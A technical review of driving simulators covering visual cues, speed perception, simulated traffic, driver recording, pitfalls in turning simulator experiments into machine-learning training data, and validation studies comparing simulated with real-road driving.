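Flat screens lack some depth cues. Both eyes converge on a surface a metre or two away, and moving the head does not shift near objects against far ones. Kemeny, Colombet and Denoual (2015), in *How to Avoid Simulation Sickness in Virtual Environments during User Displacement*, count this shift, called motion parallax, among the most important cues to depth. A headset that tracks the head can supply it. *Interactive Inference* (2025) used a simpler solution on a curved monitor, a floating bar on the windscreen as wide as the bumper of the car ahead should look at the best following distance. Drivers tried to keep the two widths equal. The resulting data measure how well people match widths, so they would be a poor basis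 for a model of how people choose a following distance.

### Judging speed

Drivers judge speed largely from optic flow, the streaming of the scene past the eye. A roadside object at sideways distance y and at an angle φ from the direction of travel moves across the view at

ω = (v / y) sin² φ

where v is the car's speed. At 80 km/h, a post 4 metres to the side moves at 57 degrees per second when it reaches the edge of a 50-degree screen, and at 239 degrees per second at the edge of a 120-degree screen. A narrow screen therefore cuts off the fastest part of the flow, and large simulators have wide ones. According to *TRAVERSE*, the US Federal Highway Administration's simulator has a 200-degree display.

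Jamson tested whether the width or the sharpness of the picture matters more. The study had 287 people drive a simulated copy of a rural road where roadside cameras had already measured speeds, with a view of 50, 120 or 230 degrees and with the coarser or finer picture. Jamson concludes that a wider view brought speed and lane position closer to reality, that sharpness made no difference, and that designers who must choose between the two should choose width.

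The speeds only partly support this recommendation. On the approach to an S-bend, real drivers averaged 64 km/h and the simulator groups 47 to 59 km/h. The group closest to the real speed had the narrowest view and the coarser picture. With the finer picture, drivers with the widest view took the middle of the first bend about 6 km/h too fast. On the straight, every group drove 8 to 14 km/h too fast. Jamson suggests that the results may be inconsistent because each group consisted of different people. Jamson did not test overtaking or reading distant signs, so the recommendation does not extend to them.

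Other studies suggest that the width of the view matters more for speed perception. *Investigating the influence of visuospatial stimuli on driver's speed perception* cites a finding by Lidestam and colleagues that people choose lower speeds when the field of view is larger. In *Evaluating perception in driving simulation experiments*, Kemeny and Panerai report evidence that drivers can estimate speed correctly from the image if the view is wide. They also report that felt motion contributes more to judging distance than researchers had expected.

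Engineers can also change how fast a simulated drive seems by changing the virtual camera's field of view. Colombet, Paillot and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Scale Factor for Speed Perception*, varied this field of view while keeping the screen the same size. Twenty people first rode at 50 or 90 km/h with the speedometer hidden and the sound off, then tried to reproduce that speed with the camera's field of view set between 0.70 and 1.30 times the screen's. The wider the camera's view, the slower they drove, and nobody noticed the change. When the camera's view was 15 percent narrower than the screen's, the speed seemed about 10 percent lower.

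Most simulators need the opposite correction, because their drivers go too fast. In that direction, the first step, from 1.00 to 1.15, had no significant effect, and people drove faster than before in a third of those trials. Widening the camera's view also makes everything on the screen smaller. A factor of 1.3 would make the car ahead look roughly a quarter smaller, about as much as in Stam's uncalibrated simulator, so correcting speed this way may make drivers judge distance less accurately.

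Sound also affects how fast a car seems to be going. *A perspective review on the role of engine sound in speed perception* describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of filmed drives and judged the car to be slower when the noise inside it was 5 decibels quieter.

Romano and colleagues name poor speed perception as a major weakness of simulators. They expected it to distort most the speed at which their truck drivers entered a bend, because drivers have few cues when choosing that speed. They therefore discarded the entry speeds and analysed only the middle of each bend, where drivers could also judge their speed from the platform's sideways push. Even there, the drivers slowed down too little for tight bends.

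Some misjudgement of speed comes from drivers rather than from simulator displays. In *The influence of freeway curve characteristics on drivers' speed perception accuracy*, drivers estimated their speed on real motorway curves and in a simulator, and generally underestimated it at high speed. The researchers concluded that the simulator reproduced both the speeds people chose and the speeds they perceived. On that evidence, drivers would still underestimate high speeds in a simulator that reproduced speed perception perfectly.

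The picture also has to change often enough. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 80 km/h advances 0.74 metres between one picture and the next, so a road texture that repeats every 0.74 metres would seem to stand still. Irregular textures and higher frame rates avoid this, and higher frame rates also shorten the delay between the driver's action and the picture. Kemeny and colleagues give limits for this delay of 50 milliseconds for driving simulators and 20 for headsets, because the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves takes only about 20 milliseconds. Renault's engineers measured a picture delay of 75 milliseconds in their Ultimate simulator, which exceeds the limit for driving simulators.

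### The other traffic

Some experiments need no traffic. The truck drivers on Sim IV met no other vehicles, so Romano and colleagues could study each bend or slope on its own. The simplest way to control other cars is a script, which might make the car ahead brake when the participant is two seconds behind it. Drivers soon learn to expect scripted events, but a script can vary them. In *The detection of drowsiness using a driver monitoring system* (2019), researchers in Iowa partly randomised the order and spacing of traffic on a night-time motorway, where drivers met two or three slower vehicles and two or three faster ones every ten minutes.

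Rule-based traffic reacts to the participant. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, computes each car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explain that such rules reproduce traffic as a whole fairly well but not the differences between individual drivers or the way people adapt. The usual alternative is to replay recorded vehicles, whose movements are real but which cannot respond to the participant. If the participant brakes harder than the recorded driver did, the replayed car behind drives through the participant's car.

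Learned traffic tries to combine realism with reaction. In its simplest form, a program π learns from N recorded situations s and the action a that a human took in each, by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the mismatch between the program's action and the human's. A low L does not guarantee good traffic. Each small error puts the program in a situation slightly different from the recorded ones, where its next error may be larger.

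The other driver can also be a person. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) used data from pairs of people who wore headsets and shared one virtual world. Each pair went through seven encounters at a junction where it was unclear who had the right of way. This setup produces real negotiation between drivers, but researchers have less control because no two pairs produce the same encounter.

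Participants adapt to unrealistic traffic, and this affects the data. If cars on a simulated motorway always brake smoothly for anyone who cuts in, participants will learn that small gaps are safe and accept them, and a lane-changing model based on their data will do the same. If the car ahead never speeds up or slows down abruptly, the recordings will contain few clear reactions from which to estimate a driver's reaction time. Stam found that the effect of speed on the time people needed to reach the requested headway differed between the simulator and the motorway, and suspects that this was because other vehicles behaved differently in the two places.

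### Scenes from recordings and neural networks

Artists and programmers build most simulator scenes by hand. Newer methods reconstruct a scene from camera recordings of a real road, or generate the picture with a trained neural network. So far, mainly developers of automated driving use these methods. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recordings into scenes for the CARLA simulator and leaves roadside elements and moving objects for future work.

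*Apollo World* (2026) notes that reconstructed scenes can show visual errors from viewpoints that the recording did not cover. For a human driver, this is the most serious known fault. The car that made the recording usually stayed in its lane, so the picture is likely to be worst when a participant swerves to avoid a crash, which is the moment that interests the researcher most. Objects added later, such as a pedestrian who steps out, may also look different from the rest of the scene.

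*CausalDrive* (2026) comes closer to a driving simulator, since a person steers through generated video in real time. But the person uses four keyboard keys, which cannot record how far someone presses a pedal. The paper sets a minimum of 10 frames per second for interactive use. At that rate each picture lasts 100 milliseconds, twice the total delay that Kemeny and colleagues allow, and a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres between pictures. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, describes how small errors accumulate over long runs until the generated world drifts or contains things that should not be there. This is a problem for sleepiness experiments, which may last four hours.

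### Recording the driver

The basic record is a log of the steering wheel, the pedals and the state of the vehicle. Paschalidis and colleagues logged these 60 times a second at Leeds. The large Iowa simulator logs 240 times a second, which the sleepiness researchers reduced to 60 for analysis. The shared junction world logged about 18 times a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels 0.5 metres between samples at 60 per second and 1.5 metres at 18. The slower log also gives the start of braking only to within about 56 milliseconds.

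Eye trackers and cabin cameras film the driver, usually in infrared light so that they also work in the dark. Software estimates head position, gaze direction and the distance between the eyelids from the images. *MRDrive* (Ebel, Getselev and colleagues, 2026) combines a headset with a real car cabin and records where people look and what they touch. A simulator makes gaze data easier to interpret, since the program has the position of every virtual object and can work out which one lay in the line of sight. The result is still limited by the tracker's accuracy, because an error of one degree is 2.6 metres at a distance of 150 metres, more than the width of a car.

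The Iowa researchers used the kind of camera that car makers install, mounted on the steering column. It took 10 readings a second, so a short blink may produce only one reading or none, and the researchers considered some of their measures questionable for that reason. They left 4 of the 20 participants out of the models because the camera recorded only part of their drives.

Sensors for body signals must touch the skin. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heartbeat, electrodes on the hand pick up changes in sweating, and a cap or headset measures the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Sweating changes a second or more after an alarming event, so it can show that the event had an effect but not how quickly the driver reacted. EEG signals are very weak, and blinks and jaw movements easily mask them. The Iowa participants wore a ten-electrode EEG headset and pressed a button on one finger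 when prompted, while an observer rated their sleepiness about every ten minutes.

All these devices have to share one timeline. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts in a million gains 0.18 seconds in an hour and 0.7 seconds in a four-hour drive, enough to misplace a braking reaction. Researchers can send every device a common signal at the start and end, or write everything into one file as it arrives. The Iowa team recorded its camera data in a single file, reading the camera over the CAN bus, the data network inside a car. Even a single file leaves an error, because the log records when the program switched on the brake lights of the car ahead, but the driver sees them only when the picture appears. With a picture delay of 75 milliseconds, every reaction time in the log is 75 milliseconds too long.

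### Exact values and noisy sensors

The simulator's own values for the vehicle and its surroundings have no measurement error, whereas on the road instruments have to estimate them.

| Quantity | In the simulator | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | Exact | Radar, laser or camera |
| Own speed | Exact | Wheel sensors or satellite positioning |
| Radius of a bend | Exact, from the road design | Speed divided by rate of turn |
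| Position in the lane | Exact | Camera, if the markings are visible |
| Grip of the road | Set in advance | Rarely known |
| Gaze and sleepiness | Estimated | Estimated, often in poorer light |

Instruments used on real roads can fail. At the longest distance in Stam's test, the car's radar could not separate the car ahead from the trees and lamp posts beside the road, so Stam had to use a tape measure. Roadside video covers only a short stretch of road. Paschalidis and colleagues used film of a British motorway in which only 320 metres of road were usable. After filtering, it gave about 5 seconds of data per driver, compared with about 200 seconds from the simulator.

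Errors grow when analysts calculate speed and acceleration from positions. If each position has an independent error of size σ and the measurements are Δt apart, the typical errors are

speed: √2 σ / Δt  acceleration: √6 σ / Δt²

If positions are measured ten times a second with an error of 10 centimetres, the calculated speed is wrong by about 1.4 m/s and the acceleration by about 24 m/s², more than twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage. Analysts therefore smooth the data, which also makes real braking look weaker and longer than it was. Time to collision is also sensitive to these errors because it is the estimated gap divided by the estimated closing speed. For a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 2 m/s it is 15 seconds, but an error of 0.5 m/s in the closing speed can give anything from 12 to 20 seconds.

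A model trained on exact values can fail on such data for a reason that goes beyond random mistakes. It gives its inputs too much weight. In the simplest case, a linear model with one input, the best weight for a noisy measurement is the weight for the exact value multiplied by

S² / (S² + ε²)

where S is the spread of the true values and ε that of the sensor's errors. In the Californian motorway data of Paschalidis and colleagues, the speed difference between following cars had a spread of 1.2 m/s. A sensor with errors of 0.6 m/s would call for 80 percent of the original weight, and one with errors of 1.2 m/s for half. A warning system that kept the simulator's weight would overreact to every flicker of the sensor and sound false alarms.

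Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, include sensor noise among the causes of domain shift in automated driving. Moving the camera causes similar problems for programs that recognise what a driver is doing. Developers can add random errors, delays and gaps to the simulator's values before training, but this works only as far as the added faults resemble the real ones. For example, a radar that mistakes a lamp post for a car may report the same wrong distance for several seconds, and a model trained only on random noise will treat that distance as reliable.

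## Turning a simulator experiment into training data

A simulator experiment shapes the behaviour it records, however accurate the instruments are. Before fitting a model, researchers recruit drivers, let them practise, instruct them, stage events, label the recordings and divide them into training and test sets. Each step can add something that ordinary driving lacks or leave out something that it includes.

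### Who takes part and who finishes

Participants are volunteers, usually those who are easy to reach. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied when people switch on a system that holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead. They recruited 31 people through posters, word of mouth and social media. Two dropped out with simulator sickness and the researchers discarded their data, leaving 22 men and 7 women with an average age of 32. Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová (2022), in *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator*, tested 30 drivers with an average age of about 22.

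Dropout can skew a sample further. *Detecting driver stress and hazard anticipation using real-time cardiac measurement* began with 34 people, lost five to motion sickness and two to poor heart recordings, and analysed 21 men and 6 women. Researchers who compared a Hyundai with its simulated copy report that older people are more prone to sickness in simulators. If so, the older drivers who remain are those who tolerate the simulator. Analysts can give more weight to an under-represented age group, but they cannot recover how the people who left would have driven.

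### Practice and instructions

People new to a simulator need time to learn the controls, or their trouble with the pedals ends up in the data. Participants at Leeds practised for about 15 minutes with a researcher in the back seat, and those in *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* practised for five. But practice also teaches people what the experiment is about. In *A Neuroergonomic Approach Fostered by Wearable EEG for the Multimodal Assessment*, the practice drive included two of the engine-failure alarms that the researchers later used to measure reaction times. Halin and colleagues used the test route for their second practice drive, so each person's sixth and last test drive was their seventh trip along it.

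Drivers can also learn habits in a simulator that would not work in a real car. In the simulator Halin and colleagues used, pressing the brake pedal while the cruise control was on neither switched it off nor slowed the car, so drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel instead. In production cars, touching the brake normally does both. A model of how people take back control, trained on these recordings, would reflect the simulator's controls rather than those of a production car.

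Instructions to drivers can determine the behaviour that a model is supposed to predict. In *A Simulation-Based Study of the Effect of Brake Light Flashing Frequency*, drivers had to stay 13 metres behind the car ahead at 50 km/h and 32 metres behind it at 80 km/h, which are time headways of 0.9 and 1.4 seconds. A fixed gap is sensible for studying reactions to brake lights, but a model of following distance trained on the same data would mostly reproduce the instructions.

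Paschalidis and colleagues created time pressure by telling their 36 drivers that they would pay a financial penalty if they took more than 35 minutes. An emoji on the dashboard turned green, amber or red, supposedly to show whether they were on schedule, but the researchers had fixed the colours in advance for each stretch of road. The car-following data come from the one of six stretches where speeds and gaps were closest to those on real motorways, and drivers saw all three colours there. The researchers argue that real drivers are sometimes in a hurry too, which is true, but a roadside camera cannot show how many are, so nobody can check whether the simulator data contain a realistic amount of time pressure.

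Prescribed distraction has a similar weakness. Halin and colleagues had a voice read out sums such as 83 + 42 whenever the car reached certain points on the route, regardless of traffic. On real roads, drivers choose when to do a distracting task. Ljung Aust, Engström and colleagues (2011) note in *Effects of forward collision warning, initial time headway and repeated scenario exposure* that people spend longer on such tasks when the gap to the car ahead is larger. Recordings of prescribed tasks show how distraction affects driving once it has begun, but they may overstate the risk on real roads because they include moments when a driver would have waited.

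### Staging danger that is not real

*Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021) compares reactions to the same hazard in a real car and in a simulator. Drivers circled a private track, or its virtual copy, at set speeds for about 20 minutes. Twice, while they were driving at 60 km/h, a gym ball one metre across suddenly rolled into their path. While drivers were holding their speed, their driving and body signals were about the same in the car and the simulator. When the ball appeared, only the real car produced a stress reaction, with heart rate rising by about 5 beats a minute and breathing by about 2 breaths a minute.

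Braking was 20 percent more frequent in the simulator than in the real car, even though nothing in the simulator could hurt the drivers. The result is hard to interpret because the 28 people who drove in both always drove the real car first and had already met the ball. To check for this, the researchers added 13 people who drove only in the simulator. Whatever the reason for the extra braking, a program trained to detect fright from heartbeats in a simulator would be learning from people who were not frightened.

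### Expectancy and surprise

Drivers brake sooner when they expect a hazard, and simulator participants have good reason to expect one because they may meet several emergencies in an hour. On the road, emergencies are so rare that being ready for them all the time would be exhausting.

The usual reference values come from Green's 2000 review. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) summarises that review and Summala's objection that surprised drivers react faster when the situation is urgent. The table lists these values alongside two measurements.

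| Situation | Brake reaction time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fully expected signal | 0.70–0.75 s | Green's review |
| Unexpected but common event, such as brake lights ahead | 1.25 s | Green's review |
| Surprise, such as something suddenly entering the driver's path | 1.5 s | Green's review |
| Surprise in an urgent situation | 1 s or less | Summala |
| Unexpected object, controlled conditions and open road | 1.1 s | *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* |
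| Animal running out from behind a tree, simulator | 0.73 s | Čulík and colleagues |

Participants in the study by Čulík and colleagues did not know that an animal would appear, yet on average they reacted as fast as people in Green's review who fully expected a signal. They were young and concentrating on an unfamiliar simulator, which probably made them more alert than commuters. They were even more careful before the second obstacle and kept checking the edge of the road.

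Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström (2010), in *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure on emergency braking*, measured how drivers' reactions change when an emergency is repeated. Forty people in a fixed-cab simulator met a car ahead that braked suddenly, six times. The second time, they released the accelerator 374 milliseconds sooner than the first, which is about 10 metres of travel at 100 km/h. Moving the foot to the brake took as long as before, so the gain came from noticing and deciding. Half of the participants also had to count backwards in sevens, which delayed the release by 178 milliseconds. That delay did not change significantly with repetition. Reaction times from the repeated events were therefore too short to represent unexpected braking, but the comparison between busy and undisturbed drivers still held.

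Repeating an emergency in a simulator can change the measured difference between drivers with and without a system. In *Improving the Evaluation Process for Active Safety Functions*, Ljung Aust (2012) describes a test of a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent. At the first emergency, drivers with the warning reacted no faster than drivers without it. When the emergency was repeated, the warning had a strong effect. Ljung Aust attributes this to a change of strategy, in which drivers stopped judging the situation and simply braked when they heard the warning. Averaging all the events would have shown a benefit that surprised drivers did not get.

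In another experiment, repetition had the opposite effect. Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2015), in *Repeated Measures Testing of Driver Collision Warning*, gave 32 people a night-time drive with a distracting task and one collision threat, then repeated the threat about ten minutes later. Some drivers had the warning both times, some never, and some only once. Including the second event reduced the difference between driving with and without the warning. Because repetition can bias results in either direction, no general correction factor can fix the error. Tijerina and colleagues advise researchers either to study these carry-over effects or to avoid repeating surprise events.

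An older road study, Johansson and Rumar's *Driver's brake-reaction times*, did use a correction factor. They stopped 321 drivers on a highway and told them that they would hear a signal to brake somewhere in the next ten kilometres. They also tested five drivers repeatedly, both forewarned and by surprise, and multiplied the large group's times by the ratio of the small group's surprised times to its forewarned times. This method assumes that surprise slows everyone in the same proportion, and they estimated that proportion from five drivers.

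### What a reaction time measures

Markkula and colleagues doubt that a single reaction time can describe how drivers respond in an emergency. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, and found that drivers typically began braking less than a second after the car ahead was visibly looming, and sooner when it loomed faster. A long reaction time measured from when the brake lights come on may therefore be mostly the driver waiting until the situation looks urgent.

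Suppose a driver follows another car at 100 km/h with a headway of 2 seconds and always brakes half a second after the time to collision drops to 5 seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 0.3 g, the time to collision reaches 5 seconds after 2.9 seconds, so the recorded reaction time, measured from the start of that braking, is 3.4 seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 0.6 g, the recorded reaction time is 2.1 seconds. The driver behaves identically both times, so the 1.3-second difference comes from the experimenter's script. A model that includes the gap and the closing speed can be fitted to this behaviour using either event, but one that stores only reaction time will be wrong in any situation that differs from the script.

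### Keeping the surprise

The cleanest way to record surprise manoeuvres is to give each driver only one critical event, but this takes many drivers. In *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures*, Benderius, Markkula and colleagues (2013) had a car overtake 24 truck drivers, pull in and brake hard on a slippery road. Eight drivers never tried to steer round it, seven steered but hit it, and one steered so early that the researchers excluded the case. That left eight usable manoeuvres, and at that rate 40 would take 120 drivers.

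Experimenters also hide the purpose of the study. Gemonet and colleagues held the real and simulated drives a few weeks apart and presented them as two independent studies. Čulík and colleagues had participants wait their turn in another room so that they would not see the obstacles beforehand. A distracting task can also hide the purpose, because drivers assume it is the subject of the experiment.

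When events must be repeated, researchers add catch trials, which begin like the emergency but end harmlessly. After the surprise event, Benderius and colleagues told their drivers what was coming and mixed six emergencies with eight catch trials in which the car ahead braked and then sped up again. They also increased the braking in the repeated emergencies from 0.35 g to 0.45 g to offset the drivers' faster reactions. Drivers still began to steer earlier, 3.3 seconds before the collision point compared with 2.9 seconds in the surprise event. However, drivers who turned the wheel far and fast when surprised also did so in the repeats, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. Repeated events may therefore be usable for modelling how people steer, though not when they start. The comparison covers only eight drivers who avoided the crash.

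Ljung Aust doubts that catch trials and random timing can keep drivers from becoming more prepared for repeated events. These methods cannot restore surprise, because a driver who is unsure whether the car ahead will brake is still watching it. In *Accelerated testing of FCW for trucks*, Fors, Hjälmdahl and Hjorth (2010) name the risk that repeated events may also change how people drive between them. This would matter for anyone who uses the quiet stretches of an emergency experiment as examples of normal driving.

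### Labels

Most learning programs need a label for each piece of a recording, such as "distracted" or "braking for a hazard". Labels come from the scenario script, observers or the drivers themselves.

The script gives exact times, but it records what the experimenter did, not the driver's mental state. If a researcher labels a whole eight-minute drive "distracted" because the driver had to do sums, the label also covers the pauses between sums. Events that always occur at the same place, like the engine alarms in the Neuroergonomic study, make drivers comparable, but a program may learn to use the location as a false clue.

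Observers can judge things that no script contains. In the marijuana study, a trained evaluator replayed each drive and marked errors as present or absent. Observers also disagree, and a simple percentage hides it. Suppose two people each mark 10 percent of clips as distracted and give the same answer on 88 percent of all clips. If they had marked clips at random, they would have agreed on 82 percent. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

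κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

One observer marked only four of every ten clips that the other had marked as distracted. A program trained on either observer's labels would learn to copy that observer's judgment.

Drivers' own ratings are the only direct measure of states such as effort, nausea or sleepiness, but they are coarse. Gemonet and colleagues asked for ratings of mental demand after a 20-minute drive, so a single rating would have to serve as the label for every second of it.

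### Splitting by driver

Researchers test a program on recordings it has not seen in training. This test is far too easy if clips of the same person appear in both the training and test data. In an invented example, two tired and two alert people drive, and each drive is cut into 100 clips. A program gives each new clip the label of the most similar clip in its training data. Clips of one person resemble each other most because the seat position and the grip on the wheel stay the same, so the program can label a clip correctly by matching it to the same driver, without detecting tiredness.

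If the researchers choose 80 clips per driver at random for training and test on the rest, the program matches every test clip to the same driver and gets all 80 right. In a leave-one-driver-out test, it trains on three drivers and has to match the fourth to somebody else:

| Driver | True state | Most similar other driver | Correct, random split | Correct, driver left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
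| A | Tired | C (alert) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 100 |
| B | Tired | A (tired) | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 |
| C | Alert | A (tired) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 100 |
| D | Alert | C (alert) | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 |
| All | | | 100% | 50% |

The program has learned to recognise four people, not tiredness. Real cases are less extreme, but the truck drivers' steering shows how distinctive one person's driving can be. Recording every driver both tired and alert makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it, because clips cut from the same minute are still nearly identical. The left-out drivers must also play no part in choices made while developing the program. If researchers try 50 versions and keep the one that does best on those drivers, they have in effect used them for training.

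The table also shows why 400 clips of four people are not 400 cases, as each left-out driver is either all right or all wrong. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent samples to which N correlated ones are equivalent:

n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of samples per driver and ρ the share of the variation that lies between drivers rather than within each one. With 20 drivers, 500 clips each and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 clips are worth about 40. Recording 1,000 clips per driver leaves the figure at 40, whereas recruiting 20 more drivers doubles it. Even with ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 clips are worth only about 200.

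The margin of error on a detector's accuracy depends on how many independent cases the clips represent. A detector that scores 80 percent on 10,000 independent clips has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. If the clips amount to only 20 independent cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62 to 98 percent.

The Leeds car-following data consist of 7,191 samples, one per second, from 36 drivers. If samples from the same driver had a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the data would be equivalent to about 72 independent samples. Paschalidis and colleagues account for part of this correlation by giving each driver a personal reaction time, but they otherwise treat a driver's samples as independent, which leaves out other lasting habits, such as following closely. Long recordings are still useful for some questions, such as how one person's acceleration changes as the gap closes,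 for which 200 seconds are better than 5.

### Events at the wrong frequency

Staged data contain far too many emergencies compared with real driving. In the repeated part of the truck experiment, cars overtook each driver 18 times, and 14 of them pulled in and braked hard. A program trained on these recordings would learn that an overtaking car brakes hard 78 percent of the time.

Reweighting corrects such proportions. During training, the program's error on each example counts in proportion to a weight

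w = (frequency on the road) / (frequency in the simulator)

If one overtaking car in 10,000 on real roads brakes hard after pulling in, each hard-braking example gets a weight of about 0.00013 and each harmless one a weight of 4.5. With these weights, the program treats overtaking cars as mostly harmless. But almost all the weight is on the harmless examples, and the experiment had only 96 of them, four per driver. Those 96 have to represent every ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, at all speeds and in all weathers.

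Weighting also changes only how much each example counts, not its content. If drivers expected the emergencies, the weighted data will still show drivers who expected them. Weighting can't add events that nobody staged, and experimenters choose events partly because they are easy to measure. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* used only hazards straight ahead that drivers could anticipate from about 50 metres away, and for which slowing down early clearly showed that the driver had noticed. That suits a test of hazard perception, but a braking model trained on such data would have no examples of a child running out from between parked cars.

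Field data are the only source for how often events happen on real roads, but they include few emergencies. By spring 2014 the SHRP 2 database held 46 rear-end crashes and 211 near-crashes, according to Markkula and colleagues. That is enough for a rough overall rate, but dividing the 46 crashes by speed, weather, light and whether the driver was looking at the road leaves only a few in each group and none in many.

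## How driving in a simulator compares with driving on the road

Researchers also use field data to check whether people drive in a simulator as they would on a road. In a validation study, they record the same measures on a real road and on a virtual copy of it, then compare the results.

### Building a fair comparison

Ideally, the same people drive in the simulator and on the road, so that a habitually fast driver is fast in both sets of data and does not distort the comparison. If the drivers differ, the two groups should match in age, experience and preferably their reasons for travelling. The virtual road should copy the lane widths, bends, signs and speed limit of the real one, and the measuring instruments should match too. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, Hanowski, Morgan and colleagues put identical recorders in training trucks and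 a truck simulator, and the same instructors gave the same driving test in both.

The order of the drives matters as well. Blana reports a 1982 experiment by Blaauw in which some people began in a real car and others in the simulator. Their average speeds were:

| Order | Real car | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Real car first | 104.1 km/h | 109.8 km/h |
| Simulator first | 107.0 km/h | 101.2 km/h |
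| Average of both orders | 105.6 km/h | 105.5 km/h |

Both groups drove almost 6 km/h faster the second time, whether they were in the car or the simulator. From the first group alone, Blaauw would have concluded that simulators make people drive too fast, and from the second alone, too slowly. Unlike the speed difference, the difference in lane-keeping did not cancel out across the two groups. The standard deviation of lane position, which measures how much a car wanders within its lane, was 17 to 19 centimetres in the car and 29 to 32 in the simulator.

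The road data in these comparisons also have weaknesses. The 12 studies that Blana compares had 20 drivers on average, and only one study used ordinary road users as its reference. In most of the others, people drove an instrumented car, perhaps more carefully than usual.

### What the comparisons found

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving a real vehicle on a road. In about half of them the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in a third the results were not valid. These shares do not give the chance that a particular simulator can be trusted, because the same simulator can be valid for speed but not for lane position, and a study's result depends on which of them the researchers measure. The studies also defined real-world driving in different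 ways.

Results depend heavily on the measure. The older experiments that Blana reviews show this pattern:

| Measure | Usual result in the simulator | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Higher, on straights and in bends | Slightly lower in one study, but not significantly |
| Variation in speed | Greater | Steadier use of the accelerator in one study |
| Average position in the lane | No consistent difference | – |
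| Wandering within the lane | Greater, in nine studies | – |
| Steering corrections | More frequent or larger | Fewer in one study, possibly for lack of other traffic |
| Braking from a distance | Harder to judge | – |

Average speeds in a simulator often match those on the road better than the spread of speeds does. In *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Speed Research on Two-lane Rural Roads*, the median speeds in six curves were very close to those on the road. But the 85th percentile, the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, was slightly higher in the simulator, and the 15th percentile was slightly lower. Road engineers often use the 85th percentile to set speed limits. A driver model fitted to such data would produce too many very fast and very slow drivers, even if its average were right.

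### A tunnel and a driving test

Lioi, Portera and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Road Tunnel Behavioural Studies*, recreated the 13-kilometre Fréjus tunnel between Italy and France in a simulator with a fixed base and three monitors. Fifteen people drove through it in a car and 20 professional drivers in a heavy truck. For comparison, the researchers measured the speed and lane position of real vehicles at up to five points, using film from the tunnel's security cameras.

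| | Speed in the simulator | Lane position in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | About 2 km/h lower at most points, not significant | Significantly closer to the middle of the lane |
| Trucks | Significantly lower at four of five points, for example 67.4 against 76.2 km/h | No significant difference |

Lioi and colleagues conclude that the simulator has absolute validity for car speed and truck position, and relative validity for truck speed and car position. Causes outside the simulator could explain why the results differ for cars and trucks. The researchers suggest that real truck drivers exceed the tunnel's 70 km/h limit to make up time lost in border checks, which the drivers in the simulator had not gone through. A truck about 2.5 metres wide has only 60 centimetres on each side in a 3.73-metre lane, so its driver has little room to position it differently in the simulator than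 on the road, whereas a car has almost a metre on each side.

In *Driving behaviour in a real and a simulated road tunnel* (Törnros, 1998), the same 20 people drove through both tunnels and went faster in the simulated one. Hiding the speedometer raised speeds by a similar small amount in both, and the difference in speed between the two lanes was also similar. The simulator therefore had relative validity for speed but not absolute validity.

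Hanowski and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they gave 65 trainee truck drivers a driving test. The trainees left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. The paper reports the simulator rate as 250 percent greater, but it is 2.5 times the road rate, or about 150 percent greater.

Departure rates also varied greatly between trainees, which the average does not show. About half of the trainees had done most of their practice driving in the simulator. They averaged 0.47 departures a minute there, but one person's rate of 7.56 accounts for about half of that. Without that person, the average would be about 0.23, close to the group's 0.21 on the road. The trainees who had practised only in real trucks averaged 0.49 in the simulator and 0.17 on the road, and without their worst result they would still average about 0.40 in the simulator. This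 suggests that unfamiliarity with the simulator caused much of the gap between simulator and road, although Hanowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups.

Reversing in the simulator was harder still. Trainees who had practised only in real trucks scored 97 percent on the reversing test in a truck and 61 percent in the simulator. Simulator scores were also a poor guide to which trainees drove better in a truck. Of 13 aspects of the road test, only general driving correlated significantly between simulator and truck in both groups, at about 0.5. In several others, such as railway crossings, hardly anyone made a mistake, so no correlation could have appeared. Both groups scored 89 percent in the real road test, so the simulator was about as good as a truck for teaching these trainees to drive on the road, although it was a poor place to test them.

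### Does better hardware produce more realistic driving?

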